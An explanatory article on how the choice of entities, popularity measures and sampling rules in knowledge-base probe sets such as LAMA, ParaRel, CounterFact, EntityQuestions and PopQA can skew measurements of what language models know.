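# Entity popularity and long-tail sampling in knowledge-base probes of language models

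## What a knowledge-base probe is, and why it matters which entities are in it

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Developers train it on very large collections of documents, and it learns facts from them. For example, after "Dante was born in", a good model puts a high probability on "Florence". A knowledge-base probe tests a model's knowledge of such facts. The researcher takes a collection of facts, called the probe set, from a database and turns each fact into a question or an unfinished sentence. The researcher then either scores the model's answer or examines the numbers the model computed while producing it.

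Knowledge bases are useful for testing what language models know because they supply thousands of facts in one format, with the right answers attached. They cover both famous people like Dante and people almost nobody has heard of, and language models recall facts about well-known people, places and works far better than facts about obscure ones. So two researchers who test the same model on the same kind of fact can get quite different results just because they picked different entities.

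### Triples and relations

A knowledge base is a curated database of facts about identified entities. It stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, place of birth, Florence). Probe sets usually come from Wikidata, which is edited by volunteers and hosted by the Wikimedia Foundation, the organization behind Wikipedia. In October 2026, Wikidata held more than 123 million entries.

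Each item in Wikidata has an identifier that starts with Q, such as Q2044 for Florence. The identifiers matter because different items can share a name. For example, Elvis Presley the singer is Q303, and the album *Elvis Presley* is Q610926. Relations have identifiers that start with P, and each relation comes with a description, a list of synonyms and some rules of use. Together, the relations make up the knowledge base's relation scheme.

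The definition of place of birth (P19), which CityGraph's *place of birth (P19)* reproduces, calls for the most specific location known, so a city is better than a country and a hospital better than a city. The property covers animals and fictional characters as well as people. Its objects are therefore less uniform than its name implies.

Relations also differ in how subjects and objects pair up. Place of birth is many-to-one, because each person has one birthplace but many people were born in Florence. Capital is close to one-to-one, with exceptions such as the Kingdom of Italy, whose capital was Turin, then Florence, then Rome. Occupation is many-to-many, since many people share an occupation and some have more than one, such as Marie Curie, who was a physicist and a chemist.

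### From a triple to a test

Turning a triple into a test requires a template, a sentence with slots for the subject and the object. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) wrote one by hand for each relation in their LAMA probe, such as "[S] was born in [O]". They filled in the subject, blanked out the object, and had models such as BERT, which Google trained to fill in missing words, rank about 21,000 candidate words for the blank. They defined a model as knowing a fact if it can predict the missing object.

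Whether a model gets a fact right can depend on the scoring. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, who was born in Florence, the larger version of BERT gave Rome a slightly higher probability than Florence. The model fails if only its top answer counts, but passes if the correct answer can be anywhere in its top ten. Petroni and colleagues also pointed out that rewording a prompt can bring out an answer that the first wording missed, so they treated their scores as a lower bound on what a model knows.

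A probe can also overstate what a model knows, because the model can get some answers right by guessing. On LAMA's Wikidata triples, the larger BERT model's top answer was right 32.3% of the time, while a baseline that always gave the most common object for the relation was right 22.0% of the time.

Most current models write from left to right instead of filling gaps, so the blank has to come at the end. *WikiFactDiff* (2024), a dataset for updating the facts in such models, specifies this. "The capital of ___ is ___" works well because the researcher fills the first blank and the model continues from there.

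The other option is a plain question. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on 16 Wikidata relations, with templates such as "In what city was [subj] born?" and "Who is the mother of [subj]?". A response counts as correct if it contains any accepted answer. The accepted answers include every object Wikidata lists for the subject and relation, along with alternative names.

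Some PopQA entries show what can go wrong between triple and score:

- The footballer Moon Joo-won has South Korea as his place of birth, so the question is about a city and the accepted answer is a country.
- One registered alternative name for Vienna is the single letter "W". Applied literally, the scoring rule would accept "Warsaw".
- The expected answer to "In what city was Robin Williams born?" is Christchurch, because the triple is about a mathematician of that name. A model that gives the American actor's birthplace gets no credit.

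The last problem mostly affects obscure entities, since it is the obscure namesake whose question gets misread.

### What happens inside the model

Some probes examine the model's internal states as well as its answers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and only a few of their parts matter here.

The model works on *tokens*, which are whole common words or fragments of rarer ones. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) note in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that the usual ways of splitting text keep frequent English words whole and break rare names into many tokens. An obscure subject's name therefore tends to take up more positions in the input than a famous one's.

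At each token's position the model keeps a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers. The state starts out as a representation of the token itself, and a stack of *layers* then updates it one after another. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update as

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^l$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the output of the attention part of that layer, and $f_i^l$ is the output of its feed-forward part.

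*Attention* moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a weighted mixture of what is there and at earlier positions (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). The *feed-forward block*, also called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each position separately. These blocks contain about two-thirds of a model's parameters (the numbers fixed in training), according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), so they are a natural place to look for stored facts.

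After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into probabilities for the next token. So in "Dante was born in", information about Dante has to move from the name to "in", and only attention can move it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that every update is an addition, so the state at any layer is the starting representation plus everything the attention and feed-forward blocks have added since. A researcher can remove or restore one of those contributions and see whether "Florence" disappears or returns.

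### Three claims that rest on such tests

The simplest claim is about how much a model knows, and it requires only the model's answers. A later version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, answered 35% of PopQA's questions correctly by recall, meaning that it produced the correct object with no text to consult. That percentage depends on PopQA's mix of entities, in which the PopQA researchers deliberately gave popular ones extra weight. The same model would get a different percentage with a different mix.

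Other claims concern where a model stores facts: in which layers, in attention or feed-forward blocks, and at which token positions. *KLoB* (2023) is a benchmark for methods that make such claims. One part of it uses 32 Wikidata relations with three handwritten templates each. It includes only facts that Llama2-7b got right after seeing eight worked examples. This filter is reasonable, because there is little point in looking for where a model stores a fact it doesn't know. But recall rises with training frequency, so the filter will tend to remove obscure entities, and the remaining facts provide little evidence about them.

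The remaining claim is about how a model represents a relation. A researcher might ask whether one fixed operation maps the model's hidden state for any person to that person's birthplace. The operation could be a linear relational embedding, which is a matrix and an offset fitted to a handful of examples. Such claims usually compare relations, for example when the operation works for capitals but fails for mothers, so they are especially sensitive to differences between the entities used for each relation.

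### Popularity, training frequency and the long tail

*Popularity* is how much attention an entity gets in the world. *Training frequency* is how often an entity or a fact appears in the text a model was trained on. Training frequency could directly affect what a model learns, but it is harder to measure than popularity. The PopQA paper uses monthly Wikipedia page views instead, on the grounds that matching names to entities across billions of tokens either takes a lot of computation or is inaccurate, and that the makers of models such as GPT-3 do not release their training text.

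An entity's page views usually rise with the amount of training text about it, but the two can differ for several reasons. Page views measure how much people read about an entity, not how much they write about it. They also vary by month. PopQA lists 425,312 monthly views for Namibia and 416,350 for the Netherlands, but the web seems unlikely to contain more text about Namibia.

Counting names in a corpus can mix up people who share a name. A count of "Robin Williams" would mostly pick up the actor, even if the probe is about the mathematician, whose own article had 82 views a month. Facts about a famous subject can also be rarely mentioned. Napoleon's article had 384,540 monthly views and his mother's had 3,207, so a model's training text could mention him constantly and seldom name her.

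Page views are also spread very unevenly across entities. In a hundred "place of birth" entries from PopQA, three people (Chance the Rapper, Julius Erving and the singer Babyface) account for about two-thirds of all page views, while 85 have fewer than a thousand views a month each. A plot of page views by popularity rank drops steeply, then stays low and nearly flat for a very long stretch, called the *long tail*. Researchers often split the ranking into head, torso and tail, for well-known, middling and obscure entities, but each study sets its own boundaries.

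Badhe and colleagues found no agreed definition of long-tail knowledge. They use the term broadly, to cover minority languages and dialects, underrepresented cultures, specialist fields, and events that are very recent or long forgotten. They consider low frequency necessary but not sufficient for knowledge to count as long-tail. For knowledge-base probes, it is normally enough to define the long tail more narrowly as the obscure end of a ranking of entities.

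### How the choice of entities can mislead

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model handles the relation "capital" better than the relation "mother". PopQA has triples for both. Here are two small draws from it, with the monthly page views of each subject:

| Draw | "Capital" subjects | "Mother" subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Canada (816,653), Russia (526,066), Norway (293,715) | Trojden I of Masovia (290), Maria Alekseyevna of Russia (181), Constantine I of Armenia (161) |
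| B | Bass Coast Shire (879), Himan and Heeb (397), Sésia (144) | Elizabeth II (1,291,432), Barack Obama (592,684), Abraham Lincoln (394,926) |

The model will very likely do better on capitals with draw A and on mothers with draw B. The two draws test the same relations on different entities, so a difference in scores between relations in either draw may be due only to the entities.

Popularity is a *confound* here, meaning a third factor that affects both of the things being compared, so that they vary together even if neither affects the other. In draw A, every popular subject is a "capital" subject, and the model is also likely to be right about popular subjects. Popularity can confound comparisons of internal states too. If the hidden states for "capital" look tidier than those for "mother", the reason might be a difference between the two relations, or it might be how the model represents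 famous subjects with short, familiar names.

Milder versions of draw A can arise unintentionally. In the hundred "place of birth" entries mentioned above, the median subject has about 210 page views a month, while in a hundred "mother" entries from the same dataset the median is about 7,200. This is probably because Wikidata records birthplaces for many minor athletes and politicians, while the subjects with a recorded mother are largely monarchs, gods and celebrities. So anyone who compares the two relations on PopQA as it stands is also comparing obscure people with fairly well-known ones.

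Published comparisons can have the same problem. Petroni and colleagues reported that the larger BERT ranked the right object first in 74.5% of cases for one-to-one relations such as "capital of", and in 16.1% for the birthplaces in another of their collections. Models may learn capitals more readily than birthplaces, but the gap could also arise because national capitals are far better known than most people with a Wikipedia article. The object's popularity may also matter more than the subject's, since accuracy across the study's Wikidata triples rose with how often the training text mentioned the object, but not with how often it mentioned the subject.

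Even within one relation, the effect of popularity can depend on the sample. For "capital", the PopQA researchers found that accuracy rose with the subject's popularity on their own dataset but fell on EntityQuestions, an earlier dataset also drawn from Wikidata. They traced the reversal to obscure subjects in EntityQuestions whose names contain the answer, such as the canton of Marseille-Belsunce, whose capital is Marseille. Accuracy was high for these subjects, lower in the middle of the popularity range, and high again for famous places. The trend therefore rises in a sample mostly from the upper half of that range and falls in one mostly from the lower half.

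## Tracing how entities get into a probe set

Researchers usually build a probe set by choosing relations and a source of triples, then filtering the triples with a few rules, rather than picking entities one at a time. Each rule can change the balance between well-known and obscure entities, even if the researchers adopted it for another reason.

Take place of birth. In the strictest sets, a person's birthplace gets in only if:

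1. the person has an entry in the knowledge base;
2. the entry includes a place of birth;
3. the person has an English label or an English Wikipedia article;
4. some text states the birthplace;
5. the name of the place is short enough to score;
6. the triple survives a limit on the number of triples per relation.

### How each step changes the mix

Requiring a Wikidata entry excludes nearly everyone. Even if all 123 million entries described living people, they would cover less than 2% of the world's population, and most describe other things, such as places and scientific papers. So people with entries are much better known than people in general, although many are still obscure by any ordinary standard.

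Editors probably fill in more properties for famous people, but the effect varies by relation. The gap in page views between PopQA's "mother" and "place of birth" subjects probably comes from this editing, before the researcher makes any choices.

Some published counts give a rough idea of how complete Wikidata is. *Protoknowledge Shapes Behaviour of LLMs in Downstream Tasks* (Ranaldi, Zugarini and colleagues, 2025) lists about 10.0 million triples for "sex or gender", 7.1 million for date of birth and 5.6 million for citizenship. If nearly every person with an entry has a recorded sex or gender, around three in ten have no date of birth. This estimate is loose because "sex or gender" also covers animals and fictional characters, and because the same table gives only 5.6 million triples for the item "human", which doesn't fit with 10.0 million recorded genders. The counts also don't separate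 famous people from obscure ones, so they don't show which group is missing more dates. Birthplaces are probably missing more often than birth dates, since a source can easily give a date without naming a town.

Requiring an English article favours people whom English speakers write about. A mayor with an article only in Hungarian drops out, however well known she is in Hungary. Requiring an English label is much less restrictive, because a label is just a name that an editor can add in seconds.

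The requirement that some text state the fact comes from T-REx, a dataset that most of the probe sets below draw on. Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues, in *T-REx*, matched 144 million Wikidata triples against 4.6 million abstracts from English Wikipedia, meaning the opening sections of articles. Their program found the entities named in each abstract, linked them to their database entries and worked out which pronouns referred to the article's subject. They then tried three rules for deciding that a sentence expresses a triple, and had crowd workers check 2,600 of the matches:

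| Rule | A sentence matches a triple if | Matches | Abstracts with a match | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AllEnt | it mentions both subject and object | 11.1 million | 3.09 million | 88% |
| NoSub | it mentions one of them, and the article is about the other | 5.2 million | 2.85 million | 97.8% |
| SPO | it mentions both, along with a name for the relation | 1.2 million | 0.79 million | 95.7% |

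AllEnt makes mistakes because two entities can share a sentence for many reasons. In the T-REx paper's example, a sentence about David Bowie's birth mentions both London and his mother, so AllEnt counts it as evidence that she died in London. For the "capital" relation, crowd workers accepted only 40% of AllEnt's matches.

Petroni and colleagues cite an accuracy of 97.8% for T-REx when they describe LAMA, but only NoSub reached that figure. The 11 million matches usually given as T-REx's size come from AllEnt. A wrong match doesn't make the triple false, since the triple still comes from Wikidata. But T-REx doesn't guarantee that Wikipedia states the fact, which matters to anyone who needs that to be true, for example to argue that a model must have read it.

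Matching probably favours well-known people on balance. AllEnt gets more chances to match a person who appears in many other people's articles. Linking names to entries is also harder for obscure entities. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier tests in which systems for linking names and for finding relevant passages did much worse on rare entities than on common ones. Short articles can favour obscure people, though. The whole article on a minor footballer may be one paragraph that includes the birthplace, while a celebrity's birthplace may come in a later section that T-REx leaves out.

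Limits on object length filter birthplace facts by the place rather than the person. LAMA accepts only objects that are a single token in the vocabularies of all the models it compares. One vocabulary had about 800,000 tokens and another about 30,000, and about 21,000 were common to all. The shared tokens include "Florence" but not the names of most villages. Petroni and colleagues adopted the limit because generating several tokens requires extra settings, which would obscure what they were trying to measure. As a result, LAMA strongly favours well-known objects. The limit may also favour well-known subjects a little, if famous people are more often born in big cities.

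A researcher can drop this limit. *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (2023) introduced WD-Known, a set that covers LAMA's 41 relations and keeps longer objects such as "Ball Aerospace & Technologies". The paper argues that failing to produce such names is a real limitation of some models, so a test shouldn't hide it.

Capping the number of triples per relation changes the mix of entities across the whole set, but not within a relation if the researcher picks which triples to keep at random. Wikidata has far more birthplaces than capitals, so a cap of 1,000 discards nearly all the birthplaces and may not discard any capitals. LAMA's two one-to-one relations have only 937 triples between them, less than half the 2,000 that the cap allows. An average over all of LAMA's triples therefore gives these small relations much more weight than they have in Wikidata.

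### How published sets apply the steps

The main part of LAMA has 41 relations from T-REx, with at most 1,000 triples each, and applies all six steps. It has no rule about popularity. *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* counts 34,039 triples in it, with averages of about 830 triples and 150 different objects per relation. That averages between five and six triples per object, but the distribution is uneven. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019), which used the same data, notes that more than half of the objects for "native language" are French.

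LAMA also covers place of birth twice, once with T-REx triples and once with 2,937 birthplaces from Google-RE, a collection of about 60,000 facts that people extracted from Wikipedia by hand. The 16.1% score in the previous section comes from Google-RE, so "LAMA's birthplaces" is ambiguous without the source.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) introduced ParaRel in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* to test whether models give the same answer when the wording changes. They wrote and collected 328 phrasings for 38 of LAMA's relations, leaving out three that were poorly defined or mixed different kinds of entity. The triples again come from T-REx, but the single-token rule now has to hold for every model in the study, including RoBERTa and ALBERT, two relatives of BERT with their own vocabularies. This left 26,813 triples.

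They also made smaller cuts to fit the phrasings. For example, most "genre" triples concern music, so they removed some with objects such as "sitcom" and "thriller". Cuts like this remove films and television programmes but keep musicians, and the two groups may well differ in popularity.

Papers report different sizes for ParaRel. *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023) lists 27,610 triples and applies the known-answer filter, keeping only those for which GPT-2 XL ranks the correct object first.

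CounterFact, introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), appears in much of the research on where models store facts and how to edit them. Each record takes a ParaRel entry and adds a false object, such as a wrong birthplace, which researchers try to make the model output instead of the true one. The set has 21,919 records, according to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024).

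CounterFact inherits ParaRel's selection, including the text requirement and the single-token rule, although neither relates to editing. Each record also has prompts about other subjects, which test whether an edit changes the model's answers about them too. The designers chose these subjects because they are close to the original subject in the model's internal states, so they can be more or less popular than the original.

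The relations that Hernandez and colleagues used in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) are more varied. They include "company CEO", for which popularity is easy to define, and "task done by tool", whose subjects are ordinary objects. The word "hammer" may be common in training text, but that has little to do with how many people look up hammers on Wikipedia. So the six steps are a poor guide to the set as a whole, and anyone comparing its relations should measure how frequent the subjects are in each one.

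To build EntityQuestions, Sciavolino and colleagues chose 24 relations that had more than 2,000 triples in T-REx and could be turned into clear questions. They avoided relations with very few possible answers, such as gender. They then randomly drew up to 1,000 triples per relation for the test set. *Entity Retrieval for Answering Entity-Centric Questions* (2024) gives the test set's size as 22,075, so most relations must be at or near the cap. EntityQuestions doesn't limit the length of objects, which lets villages and long company names back in.

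The PopQA paper says that EntityQuestions was built by sampling triples according to how often Wikipedia articles link to each entity. The EntityQuestions paper used link counts only in a separate analysis of three relations. For each relation, Sciavolino and colleagues sorted all of Wikidata's triples by the subject's link count, divided them into eight groups with roughly equal total counts, and drew up to 1,000 triples from each group. A reader relying on the PopQA paper's description would wrongly conclude that EntityQuestions controls for popularity.

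*PopQA.* This set draws on Wikidata directly, so it has no text requirement and no limit on object length. The main text of *When Not to Trust Language Models* describes the sampling as random, but the appendix gives a rule that favours popular subjects. The researchers counted how often each subject's names occur in an 800-megabyte sample of C4, a large collection of web text. For each triple they drew a random number $R$ between 0 and 1, and kept the triple only if

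$$f > e^{8R-6}$$

where $f$ is the frequency of the subject's names. Solving for $R$ gives the chance of keeping a triple:

$$P(\text{keep}) = \min\left(1, \frac{6+\ln f}{8}\right)$$

for any $f$ above about 0.0025, and zero below that. The appendix gives no unit for $f$. If it is a plain count, the rule is quite mild among names that occur at all: a triple has a 75% chance if the name occurs once and is certain to pass from eight occurrences on. Its main effect is then to exclude subjects whose names never occur in the sample. If $f$ is some kind of rate, the preference for frequent names could be much stronger, with each tenfold increase in frequency adding 29 percentage points until the chance reaches 100%. The researchers also stopped adding triples for a relation once it had 2,000.

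Because the rule counts names and not entities, it admits obscure subjects that share a name with something common. Every mention of the actor Robin Williams also counts toward the mathematician Robin Williams. PopQA also includes a magazine called *Unknown*, a film called *Black* and the city of Pierre in South Dakota, whose names often appear in ordinary text with other meanings. Questions about these subjects are also the easiest to misread. GPT-3 answered "France" when asked "In what country is Pierre?" PopQA therefore probably has more of these ambiguous questions than a uniform random sample of Wikidata would.

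The recipes compare as follows:

| Set | Relations | Must match Wikipedia text | Limit on objects | Cap per relation | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAMA (T-REx part) | 41 | Yes | One token | 1,000 | 34,039 |
| ParaRel | 38 | Yes | One token | None stated | 26,813 |
| CounterFact | From ParaRel | Inherited | Inherited | None stated | 21,919 |
| EntityQuestions (test set) | 24 | Yes | None | 1,000 | 22,075 |
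| PopQA | 16 | No | None | 2,000 | About 14,000 |

### Over-represented compared with what?

It is tempting to conclude that all these sets contain too many popular entities. Whether that is true depends on the comparison.

Compared with all people, it is clearly true, since the vast majority of people have no Wikidata entry.

The probe sets very likely also favor popular entities when compared with all entities in Wikidata. T-REx could only use entities that appear in English Wikipedia abstracts, and most Wikidata entries have no English article. PopQA favors popular entities deliberately. According to its paper, obscure entities would otherwise have dominated the set and left too few popular ones for the analysis.

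PopQA and EntityQuestions favor popular entities less than the questions people actually ask. The PopQA researchers found that popular subjects dominate Natural Questions, a widely used set of real Google search queries. They found this even though they rated each question by its least popular entity, which should make the set look more obscure than it is. PopQA's subjects are mostly obscure by comparison, despite its extra weight on popular names.

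EntityQuestions also has a long tail of obscure subjects, which suggests that LAMA does too, because both sets draw on T-REx. Matching triples to Wikipedia text evidently does not leave only famous entities. The randomly picked examples in LAMA's paper include the footballer Patrick Oboya, the politician Paul Toungui and the Bailey Peninsula in Antarctica, as well as Dani Alves and the iPod Touch. LAMA's single-token rule could still make its subjects somewhat better known than those in EntityQuestions.

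The choice between these comparisons can reverse a result. Sciavolino and colleagues tested two systems that search Wikipedia for passages containing the answer to a question. One, DPR, is a neural network that learns from example questions, and the other, BM25, matches keywords. The table shows how often the answer was somewhere in the top 20 passages:

| System | Natural Questions | EntityQuestions |
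| --- | --- | --- |
| DPR | 80.1% | 49.7% |
| BM25 | 64.4% | 72.0% |

Popularity explains part of the reversal. DPR did well on the most common entities and quickly got worse on rarer ones, while BM25 was less sensitive to popularity. But this version of DPR had been trained on Natural Questions and had not seen EntityQuestions' phrasings. When the researchers trained it on birthplace questions about other people, its score on that relation rose from 25.4% to 73.9%, close to BM25's 75.3%. A difference in scores between two probe sets can therefore reflect the form of the questions as well as the entities in them.

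The right way to sample entities for a probe set depends on what the probe set is meant to measure. Estimating how often a model will mislead its users requires sampling entities in proportion to how often users ask about them, while estimating how much of Wikidata the model has learned requires sampling closer to uniformly from Wikidata.

### Drawing triples instead of entities

One way to sample evenly from Wikidata is to put all triples into one pool and draw from it. An entity with 80 triples is then eight times as likely to come up as one with ten. Well-known entities tend to have more triples, so they come up more often.

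Data from Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, give a sense of the size of this effect. They drew 10,000 Wikipedia articles at random, after excluding very short articles, ambiguous names and entities with fewer than ten Wikidata statements. (A statement is roughly a triple.) Of the entities that remained, 62% had fewer than 20 statements, 33% had 20 to 49, and 5% had 50 or more. The paper does not give the average within each band, so the averages below are assumptions. A band's share of the draws is its share of entities times its average number of statements, divided by the sum of that product over all bands:

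| Statements | Share of entities | Assumed average | Share of draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 20 | 62% | 10 | 31% |
| 20 to 49 | 33% | 30 | 49% |
| 50 or more | 5% | 80 | 20% |

The top 5% of entities get about 20% of the draws, four times their share of entities. An average of ten statements is too low for the bottom band, because ten was the minimum for inclusion. With a more realistic 14, the top band's share of draws falls to 18%. But Wikidata also contains the entities that Giordano and Razniewski excluded for having fewer than ten statements, and including them would make the top band a smaller share of entities and so increase the imbalance.

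This matters less for most of the sets above because their makers drew triples separately for each relation. A person normally has one birthplace, so drawing from a pool of birthplace triples gives each person one chance of being picked. LAMA averages 1.08 triples per subject within a relation, so there is little imbalance between subjects. The effect is larger for relations with many objects per subject, such as occupation.

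Entities with more recorded triples also have a larger advantage when a researcher samples from several relations together, as in PopQA. A film with a recorded director, producer, screenwriter, composer, genre and country has at least six chances to enter PopQA, while a film with only a recorded director and country has two. The researcher could avoid this by drawing an entity first and then one of its triples, as Giordano and Razniewski did when they chose which of the models' statements to check.

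Sampling facts from a single relation doesn't remove the imbalance among objects. In a random sample of birthplace facts, each city appears in proportion to the number of people in Wikidata who were born there, so Paris will appear many times and most villages won't appear at all. Such a sample can cover people almost evenly and still lean heavily towards well-known places.

Ranaldi and colleagues compared a popular sample of Wikidata entities with a random one. They defined an entity's popularity as the number of triples that refer to it. Their 200 most common entities averaged about 800,000 such triples, while 1,000 entities drawn at random averaged about 50,000. They then tested whether models could match entities' names to their Wikidata identifiers. Meta's Llama-3-70B did so for 45 of the 200 common entities (22.5%) and 24 of the 1,000 random ones (2.4%).

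Even the average of 50,000 references overstates how popular the random items are. Only 88 of the 1,000 were above it, so a few heavily used items must account for much of the average, and the typical item had far fewer references. The random items also came from a list linking Wikidata to Freebase, an older knowledge base, so only items in both could be selected. And references within Wikidata are an odd measure of fame. The item for "human" has more than five million because each person's entry refers to it, and "politician" has 1.7 million for a similar reason.

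## Choosing a measure of popularity or training frequency

Ranaldi and colleagues' count of references within Wikidata is only one way to rank entities. Some measures estimate popularity and others training frequency. Roughly from cheapest to most exact, they are:

| Measure | What it counts | What it takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Page views | Visits to the entity's Wikipedia article | A free online query |
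| Hyperlinks | Links to that article from other articles | A query, or a copy of Wikipedia |
| Knowledge-base statements | Triples in the entity's own entry, or triples that point to it | A query, or a copy of the database |
| String counts | Occurrences of a name in the training text | An index of the text |
| Entity-linked counts | Passages that mention the entity, under whatever name | Running a labelling program over the text |
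| Co-occurrence counts | Passages that mention both subject and object | The same, or an index for a rough version |

### Measures that don't need the training text

Wikipedia page views are among the most common measures of popularity, according to *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2024). They are easy to collect, but an entity without a Wikipedia article has none. *The Chronicles of RIDIC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 40,914 of the 426,449 rivers in Wikidata had an English article, so English page views can't rank the other 90% or so.

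The period over which views are counted also matters. When Braslavski and colleagues ranked car models by their views in 2024, the top group included the Xiaomi SU7, which went on sale that year. Training text that ends in 2023 would contain very little about it. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) deals with this by adding up views from July 2015, when the records begin, to December 2024, when the training text of its models ends.

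Page views also depend on the language. Braslavski and colleagues found a correlation between English and Chinese page views of 0.62 for rivers and 0.60 for cars, but only 0.16 for natural disasters. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means that there is no such relationship.)

The number of Wikipedia links to an entity is a little closer to a count of its mentions. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) points out that Wikipedia's style guide recommends linking only the first mention of an entity in each article. If editors follow the guide, the number of links is roughly the number of articles that mention the entity. This count leaves out the rest of the web, which usually makes up most of a model's training text.

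Knowledge-base statements can be counted in two ways. Giordano and Razniewski counted the statements in an entity's own Wikidata entry. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, counted how many of 432,562 triples have the entity as their object. Both counts depend on what people and programs have added to the database. Braslavski and colleagues suspect that most of Wikidata's rivers came from mass imports, which can give thousands of unknown rivers equally full entries.

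All these measures rank entities, but a famous entity can have obscure facts, as with Napoleon and his mother. In *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024) therefore counted subjects together with relations. They found the entities in each Wikipedia abstract, looked up which pairs Wikidata connects, and counted each connection as one occurrence of that subject-relation-object triple. The *S count* is the number of occurrences with a given subject, and the *S-R count* is the number with a given subject and relation. In their data, George H. W. Bush is at about the 90th percentile as an entity, but Bush paired with "educated at" is only at about the 42nd.

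Because the S-R count leaves out the object, it is available before anyone knows the answer. That is useful for a system that must decide whether to trust a model's recall or look something up. It has two weaknesses as a measure of training frequency, though:

- Like T-REx's AllEnt rule, it can't tell apart two relations between the same entities, such as place of birth and place of death.
- It is zero for most obscure facts. Maekawa and colleagues found that 62% of the questions in EntityQuestions and 65% of those in PopQA never appeared among the triples they had extracted, so the S-R count can't rank them.

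Maekawa and colleagues used the S-R count to build WiTQA, a set of 14,837 questions on 32 relations. On these questions, models' accuracy rose steadily with the S count and the S-R count, but not consistently with page views. Maekawa and colleagues conclude that their counts are more robust. However, the comparison favours the S-R count, because they deliberately spread the questions across its whole range, from under five occurrences to over a thousand, and did not do the same for page views.

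### Counting names in the training text

If the training text is public, a researcher can count mentions in it. The easiest way is to count exact strings of characters. Infini-gram, an index for very large text collections, returns the number of times a string occurs. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) used a few hundred queries to Infini-gram's public service to look up every subject and object in a probe set. Entities in the "plays sport" triples averaged about 32,000 occurrences, while those in the "official language" triples averaged about 190,000.

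Measuring training frequency takes much more work if nobody has indexed the text yet. Mozafari and colleagues indexed the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two models from the OLMo family, whose developers publish their training data. The indexing took seven days on 16 machines with 380 processor cores each, and required about 100 terabytes of storage.

A study that follows a model through training also needs a separate count for each checkpoint. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) keeps running totals, so the count for each checkpoint includes only the text the model had already processed.

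String counts are a problem mainly because names and entities don't match one to one. Namesakes, such as the two Robin Williamses, make a count too high. Aliases make it too low, because a count of "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" misses most mentions of Pelé. Shared names also get more common towards the tail. English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers, for example, and Braslavski and colleagues found 3,293 non-unique names among the rivers with English articles, after removing the clarifying words that Wikipedia puts in brackets.

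Adding up the counts for all of an entity's aliases can make the total less accurate, because some aliases also refer to other things. Wikidata's aliases for Buffalo, New York, include "The Queen City", which is also a nickname for Cincinnati, and "City of Light", which usually means Paris. One alias for the United States is "us", which is also a pronoun. Mozafari and colleagues had GPT-4.1 discard every alias that might refer to something else. This removes true matches along with false ones, and it doesn't help when the entity's main name is ambiguous.

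A single total for all of an entity's names can also hide how the choice of name affects the model's answers. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked the same questions with different names for the subject. They took the names from Wikipedia's redirects, such as the one from "NYT" to "The New York Times". In a trial on PopQA with the open model Pythia-12B, changing the name changed whether the answer was correct in 23.7% of cases. For example, the model gave the wrong sport for José García Castro but the right one for Pepillo II, another name for the same footballer.

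Nishida and colleagues found that accuracy was related both to how often a particular name for an entity occurs and to how often the entity occurs under any name. The entity's total frequency often helped predict accuracy even after they accounted for the name's frequency. Probes normally use one name per entity, so recording both frequencies is worthwhile.

### Counting documents that mention both entities

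An *entity linker* is a program that finds names in a text and decides which entity each one refers to. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, ran a linker called DBpedia Spotlight over 2.1 terabytes of text. This took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. The text included the training data of two families of open models, GPT-Neo and BLOOM (for BLOOM, only the English part). They then counted the documents relevant to each question in a test set:

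1. For each entity, they stored a list of the documents in which the linker had found it.
2. They ran the linker on each question joined to all its accepted answers, because it made fewer mistakes with the extra context.
3. They took the most common entity among the accepted answers as the answer entity.
4. From the entities in the question, they took the one that shared the most documents with the answer entity.
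5. They counted the documents on both entities' lists.

For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the result is the number of documents that mention both Dante and Florence. A probe set from Wikidata doesn't need steps 2 to 4, because each triple already identifies its subject and object.

Kandpal and colleagues dropped a question if the linker found no entity in the question or the answer. They also dropped questions with a final count of zero, which they attributed to linking errors. Dropping zero counts is reasonable for popular trivia but is a limitation for obscure entities, because a count of zero could also mean that the training text never mentions the fact.

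A document can mention Dante and Florence without stating where Dante was born. To see how often this happens, Kandpal and colleagues drew 300 questions from TriviaQA and read one randomly chosen document for each. They found enough information to answer the question in 33% of the documents and some relevant information in another 27%. They counted both groups when they put the precision of their method at about 60%.

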